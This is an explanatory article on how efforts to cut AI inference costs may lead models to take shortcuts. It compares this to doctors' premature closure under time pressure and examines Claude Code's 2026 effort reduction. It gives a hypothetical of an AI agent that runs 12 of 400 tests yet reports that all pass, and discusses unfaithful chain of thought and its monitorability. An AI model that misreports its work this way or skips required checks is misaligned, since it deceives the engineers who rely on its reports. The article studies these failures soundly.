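# Inference cost pressure and shortcut behavior in deployed AI models

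## What running a model costs and what counts as a shortcut

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer, as opposed to training it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and AI companies measure and bill its use by the token. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with hard problems, but the reasoning can be many times longer than the answer, and all of it adds to the cost.

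Companies therefore try to reduce the cost of a model's reasoning by shortening it, training smaller copies of a strong model, or sending some questions to a cheaper one. These savings may lead to shortcuts, much as a doctor short of time may settle on the first plausible diagnosis and stop considering others, which physicians call premature closure. They may also weaken oversight. Developers and users read the written reasoning to find out how a model reached its answer, and that account could become less trustworthy even if the answers don't change.

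### Why written reasoning costs money

The cost of a token depends on whether the model reads it or writes it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) distinguishes two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens at the same time, which suits its parallel design. During decode, the model produces one output token per step, and every step needs the tokens before it. Generating n tokens therefore takes n serial steps however many chips the operator adds (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026), so the delay grows with the length of the output.

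Decode also ties up memory. At each step the chip reads the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) together with a stored record of the text so far, the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Arif, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs*, ran models on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and found that reasoning workloads spend more than 99% of their running time in decode. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, they put the cache at about 1.05 megabytes per token. A batch of 128 requests with 10,000 reasoning tokens each then needs

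1.05 MB × 10,000 × 128 ≈ 1.3 terabytes

for the cache alone. One H200 holds 141 gigabytes. All eight together hold about 1.1 terabytes, and the weights need much of that. Some designs get by with less (DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, compresses its cache), but longer reasoning still takes more room.

Requests in a batch share the cost of each reading of the weights, so the price per request depends on how many fit in memory. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) models the cost per token as falling in proportion to the number of requests processed together. Long reasoning fills the memory, so fewer requests fit and each bears a larger share of the cost. Arif and colleagues observed that when memory ran out, the scheduler suspended running requests and later redid part of their computation.

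Customers pay for this computation at a price per million tokens. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens and the model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning for one question. The reasoning costs 8,000 × $10 / 1,000,000, or 8 cents. If the model writes 2,000 tokens instead, the reasoning costs 2 cents. Over a million questions, the 6-cent difference comes to $60,000.

The strongest models cost more than that. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, lists prices of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. The previous version cost $50 and $10. At $40, the same cut from 8,000 to 2,000 tokens saves $240,000 on a million questions. Anthropic also offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster at double the price. This fits the trade-off between cost per token and generation speed that Erdil (2025) analyzes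 in *Inference economics of language models*.

Customers also pay for reasoning they never see. According to its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI hides reasoning tokens from developers but bills them as output, and a problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The incentive shifts under a flat monthly subscription, because the provider bears the cost of each extra token up to the plan's usage limit.

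### Falling prices and rising use

The price of a given capability is falling very fast, so it would be reasonable to expect this pressure to fade. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes work at the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests. That price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

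Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 66% a quarter when that level is new and 32% a quarter two years later. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and only about threefold on a harder one, AIME 2024. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay to get real work done.

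These figures all hold performance fixed, but customers move to stronger models and give them longer tasks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on coding agents is rising rapidly. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line.) According to the research summaries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that spending went to training models rather than inference. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

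When chips are scarce, a company has a reason to economize even if each token is cheap, because a chip that finishes one request sooner can start on another. Ma and Patterson calculate that the price per gigabyte of the specialized memory that decode depends on rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Competition is another reason to economize. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as so close in user ratings that companies increasingly have to compete on cost and reliability.

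Martin (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, argues that many applications can cut costs without losing performance by reusing stored input, removing outdated instructions and matching the amount of reasoning to the task. A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more per task. An Anthropic tutorial for users contrasts a smaller model that needs follow-up questions and revisions with a stronger one that costs less overall because it finishes in a single pass.

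### The main ways to save

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers or acts. Anthropic's documentation for the setting, *Effort*, lists levels from low to max and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." The setting affects everything the model writes, including its tool calls, so a model at low effort may gather less evidence as well as think less about it. According to the documentation, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, is more likely to skip searches or checks, or to stop early, in long agent tasks at low effort. Defaults also matter because many developers never change them. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, one level below earlier Opus models. This doesn't necessarily mean worse work, since a newer model may do more at a lower setting, and Anthropic advises developers to measure the effect on their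 own tasks.

Developers apply a length penalty during training. They reward the model for good answers and reduce the reward when its written reasoning runs long, using formulas that vary by laboratory. The trained model therefore writes less, and the user may have no setting that undoes this.

A token limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce for one question. Unlike an effort setting, which changes how the model works, a limit just cuts off the text, even mid-reasoning. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible answer appears, so the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no answer. It recommends that developers new to its reasoning models leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

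In distillation, developers train a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student has fewer weights to read at each step, and its cache is usually smaller. Arif and colleagues put the cache of a 70-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 at about 328 kilobytes per token, less than a third of that of Llama-3.1-405B. The student may still reason at length, because it learned to imitate the teacher's long reasoning, so the saving comes from having a smaller model do that reasoning. How much of the teacher's competence the student learns along with its style is an open question.

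Routing changes which model answers a question, without changing the models themselves. A router sends each question to one of several models. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. Developers can also choose a model by hand. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, GPT-6.1 Terra for lower cost and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost. Anthropic also uses routing as a safety measure, sending many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models.

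Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, for instance in 4 or 8 bits per number, so that the chip has less to read from memory at each step. It doesn't change the length of the reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined how quantization affects the explanations that models give for their own answers. They compared full-precision and quantized versions of six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they put a bias toward certain answers in the prompt and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect that bias.

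The faithfulness of the models' written explanations fell by only 3.9% on average, although 48 human readers also found the explanations of quantized models somewhat less coherent and trustworthy. One case was severe. On a dataset of short logical inferences, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B scored 90% on the planted-bias test at full precision, 92% after one type of 8-bit quantization, and 42% after the 4-bit version of the same method. Yet the 4-bit model did slightly better than the original on Wang and colleagues' other measure, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It is hard to call this a large general loss of faithfulness, but it gives an operator good reason to test the exact version it plans to deploy, and to use more than one measure.

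### Shortcuts, mistakes and brevity

A model takes a shortcut when it reaches an answer or declares a task done by skipping evidence, alternatives or checks that the task calls for. If the choice of drug depends on a patient's potassium level, a model that never looks up the level has taken a shortcut, while one that looks it up and misreads it has made an ordinary mistake. A model can be brief without taking a shortcut if it leaves out only what the task does not need, such as a restatement of the question or a third check of a simple sum.

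Someone has to look at what the model left out to tell which of these has occurred, because the result and the number of tokens are not enough. A model can skip the potassium level and still recommend the right drug, because most patients have normal potassium. A drop from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 may remove repetition, or it may remove the one check that mattered.

People can also disagree about what a task requires. An explicit instruction to run every test leaves little to dispute. Without one, the answer depends on the stakes and on professional custom, and two experienced reviewers may disagree about how much checking is enough. Comparing the same model with and without the cost-saving measure avoids part of this problem, because reviewers can usually still agree on whether the model checks less with the measure in place.

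Companies often judge brevity by its cost per correct answer, which *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* defines as

cost per correct answer = (price per output token × number of output tokens) / accuracy

At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, a model that writes 8,000 tokens per answer and is right 80% of the time costs 10 cents per correct answer. If it writes 2,000 tokens and its accuracy stays at 80%, the cost drops to 2.5 cents and, judging by accuracy alone, the missing text was padding. If accuracy drops to 60%, a correct answer still costs only 3.3 cents. The company then spends two thirds less per correct answer than it did originally, but its rate of wrong answers has doubled. The formula leaves out the consequences of wrong answers, which may be acceptable for sorting support emails but is plainly not for prescribing medication.

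### Four things a saving can damage

Besides accuracy, a saving may also harm the factual quality of the reasoning steps, the faithfulness of the reasoning, or the honesty of the model's report on its work. Any of these can get worse while the others do not.

In an invented example, a software company bills its customers each year on the date they joined. Its billing program crashes in non-leap years for customers who joined on 29 February. An engineer asks an AI agent to find and fix the bug, run all 400 of the company's automated tests and report back. The company's policy is to bill these customers on 28 February in non-leap years and on 29 February in leap years. A colleague commented on the bug report, suggesting 28 February.

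Accuracy is whether the repair works. If the agent moves these customers to 28 February permanently, the program stops crashing but bills them a day early in every leap year. Accuracy is the easiest of the four to measure, provided somebody knows the right answer.

The factual quality of the steps is how many of the statements in the written reasoning are true. Suppose the repair is correct, but the model states in the written reasoning that the programming language turns 29 February into 1 March in ordinary years, when it actually raises an error. Researchers can measure such mistakes with a step error rate, which is the share of steps that contain a factual error, whether or not the model relied on those steps. Even when the repair is correct, a false step does harm if the engineer learns from it or copies it into the documentation.

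Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's answers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe it as a match between the text and the computation the model actually performed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) looks at whether the information that decides the answer passes through the written reasoning or goes straight from prompt to answer. In the example, every step might be true and the repair correct, but the reasoning would still be unfaithful if the agent chose 28 February because of the colleague's comment and presented the date as a conclusion from the billing policy.

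Nobody can see this by reading the text, but researchers can delete the comment and run the agent again. If the agent now picks another date, the comment mattered, and they can check whether the original reasoning mentioned it. This tests disclosure, meaning whether the written reasoning reveals an outside influence that changed the answer. Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same after researchers remove half the steps, the model probably did not need those steps. The two kinds of test can disagree, since a model may depend heavily on its written steps and still leave out the hint that prompted them.

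A developer could save most of the cost of written reasoning by having the model reason in its internal states, with little or no text. Davies and Bearman see a competitive incentive to do this, but note that no developer has confirmed using such a design in a leading model. They also found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes all five of the indicators, including faithfulness, that outsiders would need to track how useful written reasoning remains for oversight.

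Honest reporting concerns what the model tells the user about the work it did. Suppose the agent runs only the 12 tests in the billing folder, then tells the engineer that all 400 pass. Its repair may be correct, and its written reasoning may accurately record that it ran 12. But the engineer normally reads only the final message, and will release the new version relying on tests that the agent never ran. A message that mentions the 12 tests and omits the other 388 is better, though the engineer must still work out that something is missing. A reviewer can check honest reporting, unlike faithfulness, without a theory of how the model thinks, because the log of commands shows which tests the agent ran.

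## Doctors diagnosing under time pressure

Doctors often have less time than they think a patient needs. ALQahtani (2021), in *The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents*, cites a survey in which 53% of physicians said they felt pressed for time during office visits. She also interviewed 17 residents (doctors training in a specialty), who felt they could not do everything their patients' care required. These reports don't show whether time pressure causes wrong diagnoses, since a doctor may feel rushed and still diagnose correctly. To test this, researchers give doctors written cases with a confirmed diagnosis, put some of the doctors under time pressure and compare their answers. Written cases leave out the physical examination and the conversation with the patient, but they give every doctor the same evidence.

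Most of this research starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). When a doctor meets a patient, they use System 1 to come up with a few likely diagnoses from patterns they have seen before, and System 2 to check those diagnoses against the evidence. Checking takes time, so the theory predicts that a hurried doctor will check less and rely more on the first idea. If that idea is wrong, the doctor makes an error called premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before checking it enough.

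One case in ALQahtani's experiments shows how this could happen. A 38-year-old man who has had ulcerative colitis for 12 years comes to hospital with bloody diarrhea and abdominal pain. He had recently taken an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, and the severe diarrhea began after six days of it. His symptoms sound like a flare-up of his ulcerative colitis, but the correct diagnosis is pseudomembranous colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that can follow antibiotics. A doctor who settles on the flare-up after the first sentence of the case may read about the antibiotic without considering whether it caused the diarrhea.

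Dual-process theory is compatible with almost any effect of hurry on diagnosis, so experiments are needed to find out whether hurry does harm. Some researchers regard quick recognition as the mark of an expert, and slow analysis as what doctors fall back on when their expertise runs out. If they are right, hurry should do little harm to an experienced doctor's diagnoses. ALQahtani also raises the possibility that hurry impairs System 1, by reducing the number or quality of a doctor's first ideas.

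### Residents who believed they were late

In ALQahtani's best-known experiment, published in 2016, internal medicine residents in Riyadh each diagnosed eight cases on a computer. She recruited 44 residents in their third or fourth year of training and excluded two who worked exceptionally slowly. Of the remaining 42, 23 worked under time pressure and 19 did not.

After every case, the hurried group saw bars showing the work and time left, with a message such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule." This feedback was fake: residents saw it however fast they worked, and there was no time limit. Two general practitioners, who did not know which group a resident belonged to, scored each diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

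The hurried residents spent 96 seconds on a case, against 152 seconds in the other group, and their average score was 0.33 against 0.51. If the missing points count as errors, the hurried group made

(1 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.67 / 0.49 ≈ 1.37

times as many, or 37% more.

In an earlier experiment, ALQahtani showed 18 of 37 residents the same kind of bars without the messages and found almost no difference in scores. Those residents scored 0.80 on straightforward cases and 0.25 on complex ones, against 0.81 and 0.26 for the rest. But the two groups' times differed by only about 12 seconds a case, which could easily be chance. Because the bars barely hurried the residents, the experiment is weak evidence of how doctors perform when they do speed up.

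A follow-up with 75 residents, published in 2018, used the bars and messages again. The hurried group took 86 seconds a case and scored 0.44 for accuracy, compared with 182 seconds and 0.53 for the unhurried group. By the same calculation, that is 19% more errors. The hurried residents spent less than half as long on each case as the unhurried group, but the loss of accuracy was only half as large as in 2016. Small experiments often overstate an effect, so the later figure is probably the better guide to its size.

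The follow-up also examined whether time pressure might impair diagnosis by upsetting doctors or by leaving them too little time to think of alternatives. After the last case, the residents rated their stress on a nine-point scale. They then saw the opening lines of each case again, with the diagnosis they had given, and wrote down any other diagnoses they had thought of. The hurried group reported more stress (5.8 versus 4.7) and fewer plausible alternatives (0.37 versus 0.51 per case).

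ALQahtani then fitted a statistical model linking time pressure, stress and the number of alternatives. Time pressure predicted more stress (standardized coefficient 0.25, where 0 would mean no relation) and fewer alternatives (−0.32). Stress did not significantly predict the number of alternatives. This is relevant to AI because a model with fewer tokens might suffer a similar harm from having less time to search, whereas a harm that worked only through anxiety would have no obvious counterpart.

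The published abstract also attributes the loss of accuracy under time pressure to stress and a shortage of alternative diagnoses, but the experiment could not test this explanation. ALQahtani acknowledges that she had to leave accuracy out of the model because the residents reported their stress and their alternatives after giving their diagnoses. They also reported the alternatives from memory, and those who hurried may have forgotten more of what they had briefly considered.

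### Faster doctors who did just as well

Two earlier experiments found no loss of accuracy. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective. The fast group took 69 seconds a case and got 44.5% right, while the careful group took 89 seconds and got 45.0% right. The difference in accuracy was well within chance.

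ALQahtani reports that Monteiro and colleagues found the same result in 2015 with a similar design, using residents and experienced emergency physicians. The fast groups took less time without a significant loss of accuracy. The emergency physicians were more accurate than the residents.

Norman and colleagues also found that residents spent 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. This may have been because good diagnosticians are both quicker and more accurate, so *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) compared each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's wrong ones. Across 117 residents, correct diagnoses took an average of 115 seconds and wrong ones 129.

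The residents chose how long to spend on each case, and they probably spent longer on cases that they found hard and were likely to get wrong anyway, so this result doesn't show that hurry is harmless. Researchers have to impose a shortage of time to learn its effects. Language models also tend to write more about harder questions, so even if a model's short answers are more often correct than its long ones, a developer can't conclude that it is safe to shorten the long ones.

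Staal and colleagues tried to induce a particular bias by first showing the residents cases meant to bring a certain diagnosis to mind, then giving them similar cases with a different answer. The method failed, because these residents did not give the suggested diagnosis significantly more often than those who had not seen the earlier cases. In an exploratory comparison, the few errors that matched the suggestion took 115 seconds, the same as correct answers, while other errors took 136 seconds. The difference between the two kinds of error was not significant. If it is real, however, someone who judges effort by response time may have trouble telling a biased error from a correct answer.

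### Less time or just the feeling of it

ALQahtani made residents feel that they were running late without reducing the time they had. A later online experiment varied the feeling of time pressure and the time available separately. Forty-two residents, most of them in Pittsburgh, each diagnosed eight difficult cases and four easier ones. The researchers told them before one half of the cases that they would have enough time, and before the other half that time was restricted.

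The actual time limit did not always match the instruction. For most cases, the researchers set it one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above or below the average time residents had needed in an earlier study. When time ran out, the case disappeared and the resident had to type a diagnosis. Typing was untimed, so the limit restricted how long residents could study the evidence.

The short limit reduced accuracy from 47.2% to 39.4%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The instruction made residents feel more rushed, but that feeling alone did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Accuracy was 41.7% when they expected too little time and 44.8% when they expected enough, a difference that could be chance.

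A short time limit may reduce accuracy mainly among people who already expect to run out of time. Residents who expected too little time were 34.1% accurate with the short limit and 49.4% with the long one. Among those who expected enough time, accuracy was nearly the same, at 44.6% with the short limit and 45.0% with the long one. However, the test for this interaction was not significant, and each figure rests on only about 80 answers. All the residents also saw a moving time bar, which most said added to the pressure, so no group was free of time pressure.

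Residents listed about 2.5 possible diagnoses per case under both time limits. This seems to conflict with the shorter lists in ALQahtani's follow-up, but the two experiments collected the lists differently. The online residents had no time limit for writing the list and may have thought of alternatives only while writing it. ALQahtani asked for diagnoses that had come to mind earlier. Neither list directly records what a doctor considered before deciding, so the evidence that time pressure makes doctors consider fewer diagnoses is weaker than the evidence that it can lower accuracy.

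The residents were less confident in their diagnoses under time pressure. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence fell from 58.4 with the long time limit to 52.8 with the short one. It also fell, from 57.2 to 53.9, when they merely believed that they had too little time.

Time pressure may matter more when doctors have to look for the evidence themselves. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, to answer 16 clinical questions. One was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days earlier could start nicotine replacement. Participants first answered from their own knowledge, then had three, six or nine minutes to search medical articles with a search engine before answering again.

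After searching, participants got 41% of the answers right when they felt they had too little time and 65% when they felt they had more than enough. Searching improved their original scores by about 10 percentage points in the first case and 29 in the second. Participants who felt rushed were also more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

These figures probably overstate the effect of hurry. Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the time limits at random, but the 41% and 65% come from grouping answers by how rushed participants said they had felt. A hard question can make someone feel rushed and also lead to a wrong answer. Before any search or time limit, participants had already done worse on the questions in the rushed group, with 31% correct against 36%. That initial gap is much smaller than the final one, so it doesn't explain the whole difference.

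### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments in which doctors diagnosed written cases. The scores are not exactly comparable because researchers treated partly correct answers differently.

| Experiment | Residents | Seconds per case, hurried / unhurried | Accuracy, hurried / unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALQahtani, bars only | 37 | 144 / 156 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| ALQahtani, published 2016 | 42 | 96 / 152 | 0.33 / 0.51 |
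| ALQahtani, published 2018 | 75 | 86 / 182 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
| Norman and colleagues | 204 | 69 / 89 | 0.445 / 0.450 |
| Online experiment with real limits | 42 | Limit varied by case | 0.39 / 0.47 |

The strength of the pressure is one possible explanation. ALQahtani notes that her instructions in the 2016 experiment emphasized speed six times and accuracy once, while those for the fast group in the Canadian experiment emphasized accuracy twice. The Canadian residents also cut their time by only about 22%, compared with 37% in her experiment. They may have dropped rereading and hesitation that had not been helping them. However, residents in the 2018 follow-up cut their time by 53% and lost less accuracy than those in 2016.

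ALQahtani also suggests that the Canadian cases were too difficult for extra time to help, because a doctor who doesn't know a disease will not find it by thinking for another minute. Her own results fit this explanation. Residents spent nearly twice as long on her complex cases as on the straightforward ones and still scored only about 0.25 on them. When she reanalyzed the four hardest cases from the 2016 experiment, the gap between the groups was no longer significant.

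But that reanalysis is weak support. It removed half the cases, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and the result (p = 0.08) was close to the usual threshold. The Canadian cases also weren't clearly harder than hers, since the careful group got 45% right, not far below the scores of 0.51 and 0.53 in her two unhurried groups. The online experiment also used difficult cases, and it did find a loss. Difficulty surely matters at the extremes, where nearly everyone is right or nearly everyone is wrong, but it doesn't neatly separate the experiments that found a loss from those that didn't.

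Her other explanation is expertise: an experienced doctor may recognize a disease at once and need less time to check. Among the more experienced half of her 2016 residents, time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy, although it still made them faster. The result for emergency physicians in the 2015 experiment is consistent with this explanation. But the comparison among her residents involved only about twenty people, and she made it after seeing the results. The explanation also fits the Canadian experiment badly, because those residents were in their second year and hers were in their third or fourth. Training differs between the two countries, but there is no obvious reason to think that the Canadians were more expert.

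The studies' designs may account for part of the disagreement. Norman and colleagues tested their fast group in 2010 and their careful group in 2011 rather than assigning residents at random. If the 2010 group happened to be slightly better at diagnosis, the study would have underestimated how much accuracy they lost by working fast. ALQahtani assigned residents at random, but her groups were small. Overall, time pressure can make doctors less accurate, especially when it takes away time they would have used well, but the loss is probably modest and doesn't always appear. An experiment on a language model could miss a similar effect if its questions were all very easy or very hard.

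### Measuring premature closure

None of these experiments directly observed doctors settling on a diagnosis too early. A wrong answer could come from ignorance, a misread test result or a slip, and even a short list of alternatives shows only what a doctor later wrote down. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe early closure more directly in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* by planting a misleading clue and timing how long people read afterwards.

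Researchers gave 12 cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each case had three versions, in which a misleading finding, a striking detail that suggested another disease, appeared at the beginning, at the end or not at all. Each student saw all 12 cases, four in each version. In one case, a lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. The examination and blood tests that follow point to cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but a student who fixes on the cancer may conclude that it has come back.

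The students read the history, the examination and the laboratory results on separate screens and moved on when they were ready. Under one hypothesis, the misleading finding would make students weigh two diagnoses against each other and so read the case more slowly. Under a rival hypothesis, it would make them settle on the wrong diagnosis and hurry through the rest.

| Misleading finding | Accuracy | Errors matching the misleading finding | Reading time per word |
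|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 seconds |

An early misleading finding cut the students' diagnostic accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11 and their reading time by about 11%. Reading time fell most on the examination screen, which they read after the history, from 0.49 to 0.41 seconds per word. The students therefore gave less attention to evidence that could have corrected them, as premature closure predicts, rather than slowing down over the conflict.

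When the misleading finding came at the end of the case, it led almost as many students to the wrong disease as when it came first, but they did not read significantly faster than students who never saw it. They had already read nearly everything by the time they reached it. A misleading finding can therefore draw people to the wrong answer even when they have read the evidence, so a rise in such errors does not prove that someone stopped early. When the finding came first, students also spent less time reading, which makes premature closure the more likely explanation for their errors.

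Confirmation bias could explain even that evidence. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have kept looking, but only for details that confirmed their first idea. This could also save time, so measuring time alone can't distinguish it from premature closure. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, considers the results a neat confirmation of premature closure. He also notes that years of research have produced little evidence that teaching people about biases reduces them.

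Al Essa and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a misleading clue on people who are already hurrying. It doesn't show that time pressure causes closure, because the researchers told all the students to imagine a busy emergency room, to work as quickly as possible and to remember that "the first impression is often correct." They suspect that this instruction made the students more susceptible, but without an unhurried group, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from it.

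Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, varied both the wording of a case and the time allowed to read it. They gave 39 emergency physicians a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One version put the typical signs at the start, in familiar medical terms, and the other scattered them through the text in plainer words. Some physicians had 62 seconds to read the case. The time limit did not significantly change whether physicians included the clot among their three most likely diagnoses. Among the 32 who did include it, those with a time limit were more likely to put it first.

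This might mean that time pressure pushes doctors toward the most prominent answer. The odds of listing the clot first were 13 times higher under the limit, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 121. This kind of shortcut does harm only when the prominent answer is wrong, and in this case it was right.

Observers can also see premature closure in what people do. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026), researchers watched nursing students treat a simulated patient and asked them to think aloud. Premature closure was the second most common bias the observers recorded, and one sign of it was ending the assessment too soon. The researchers could study a decision through both the student's spoken reasoning and behavior, much as one can study an AI agent's decision through its written reasoning and command log.

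### Three tests for the comparison with AI

A cheaper model may make more mistakes just because it stores less knowledge, so its errors alone don't show that it is behaving like a hurried doctor. The analogy holds only if the model meets three conditions.

The test is whether errors rise when only the number of tokens, the reasoning effort or another resource the operator wants to save is cut. Researchers should keep the questions and information the same, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the cut from that of a harder question or a different instruction. Telling a language model to act like a hurried doctor, as in *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning*, changes the instruction, so it is a different experiment from giving the model less room to reason. The clinical evidence is mixed but on balance suggests that cutting time does raise errors. The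 real time limit in the online experiment is the closest parallel to a limit on tokens.

To resemble premature closure, the added errors must lean toward an early or salient answer. Scattered arithmetic mistakes would show only that a model with less room to reason had become less accurate. Researchers could plant a misleading clue near the start of a question and test whether reducing the model's room to reason makes it more likely to follow the clue. They would also need a version without the clue, because students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave the tempting diagnosis even when no clue had been planted. The clinical experiments support this test only in part, since they show that hurried students follow misleading clues but not that hurry makes them more likely to do so.

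The test requires that the model's account of its work, or its stated confidence, not reveal that it did less. A user can check the laboratory results after reading that the model skipped them, but has no reason to if the explanation is as assured as before. This requirement comes from the concern about oversight more than from the clinical results, because the hurried doctors gave some warning. In the online experiment, the short time limit lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and confidence by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants in the study of literature searching also reported less confidence when they felt rushed.

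The doctors' confidence was still a poor guide to which answers to trust. Van der Vegt and colleagues found that confidence fell under time pressure whether the answer was right or wrong. In Staal and colleagues' experiment, residents were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their overall accuracy. If a cost-saving measure made a model less accurate but left its stated confidence unchanged, users would get even less warning than these doctors gave.

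## Claude Code's lower reasoning effort in spring 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, an agent that reads, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. Developers soon complained that it took shortcuts, such as editing files without reading them and stopping before the work was done. But two other changes Anthropic made to Claude Code that spring also interfered with the model's reasoning or writing, so it is hard to say how much the lower effort contributed to these problems.

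### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, gives the dates and causes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not software that used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | Introduced | Withdrawn or fixed | Purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Shorter waits, and more work within users' limits |
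| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Faster and cheaper resumption |
| Word limits on the model's messages | April 16 | April 20 | Less verbose output |

Anthropic set the default effort in Claude Code to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, and it let users do more before they reached their usage limits. Anthropic made medium the default and told users through a dialog box.

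Effort governs the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so setting it too low is known to risk shortcuts. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) advises users to raise the effort if the model went wrong by skipping a file or not running the tests.

Users of Claude Code could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that paying users of Claude's desktop version could not change the default at all. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 and called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff." Its tests had shown a small loss of quality, which Anthropic had considered worth the extra speed. A small average loss can include a larger loss on difficult tasks, and many of the complaints came from developers doing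 difficult work.

The March 26 change affected the model's access to its earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. Anthropic stores recently processed history in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but clears it after a period of inactivity. If the user returns after that, the chips have to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which resuming a 900,000-token session could consume a significant share of a user's limit.

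To save tokens, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, and then resume keeping the full history. A bug made Claude Code repeat the deletion on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. The model's context still included its edits but not most of its reasons for them. Users found that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

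The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. But idle sessions are common among heavy users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of his own open at once and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones.

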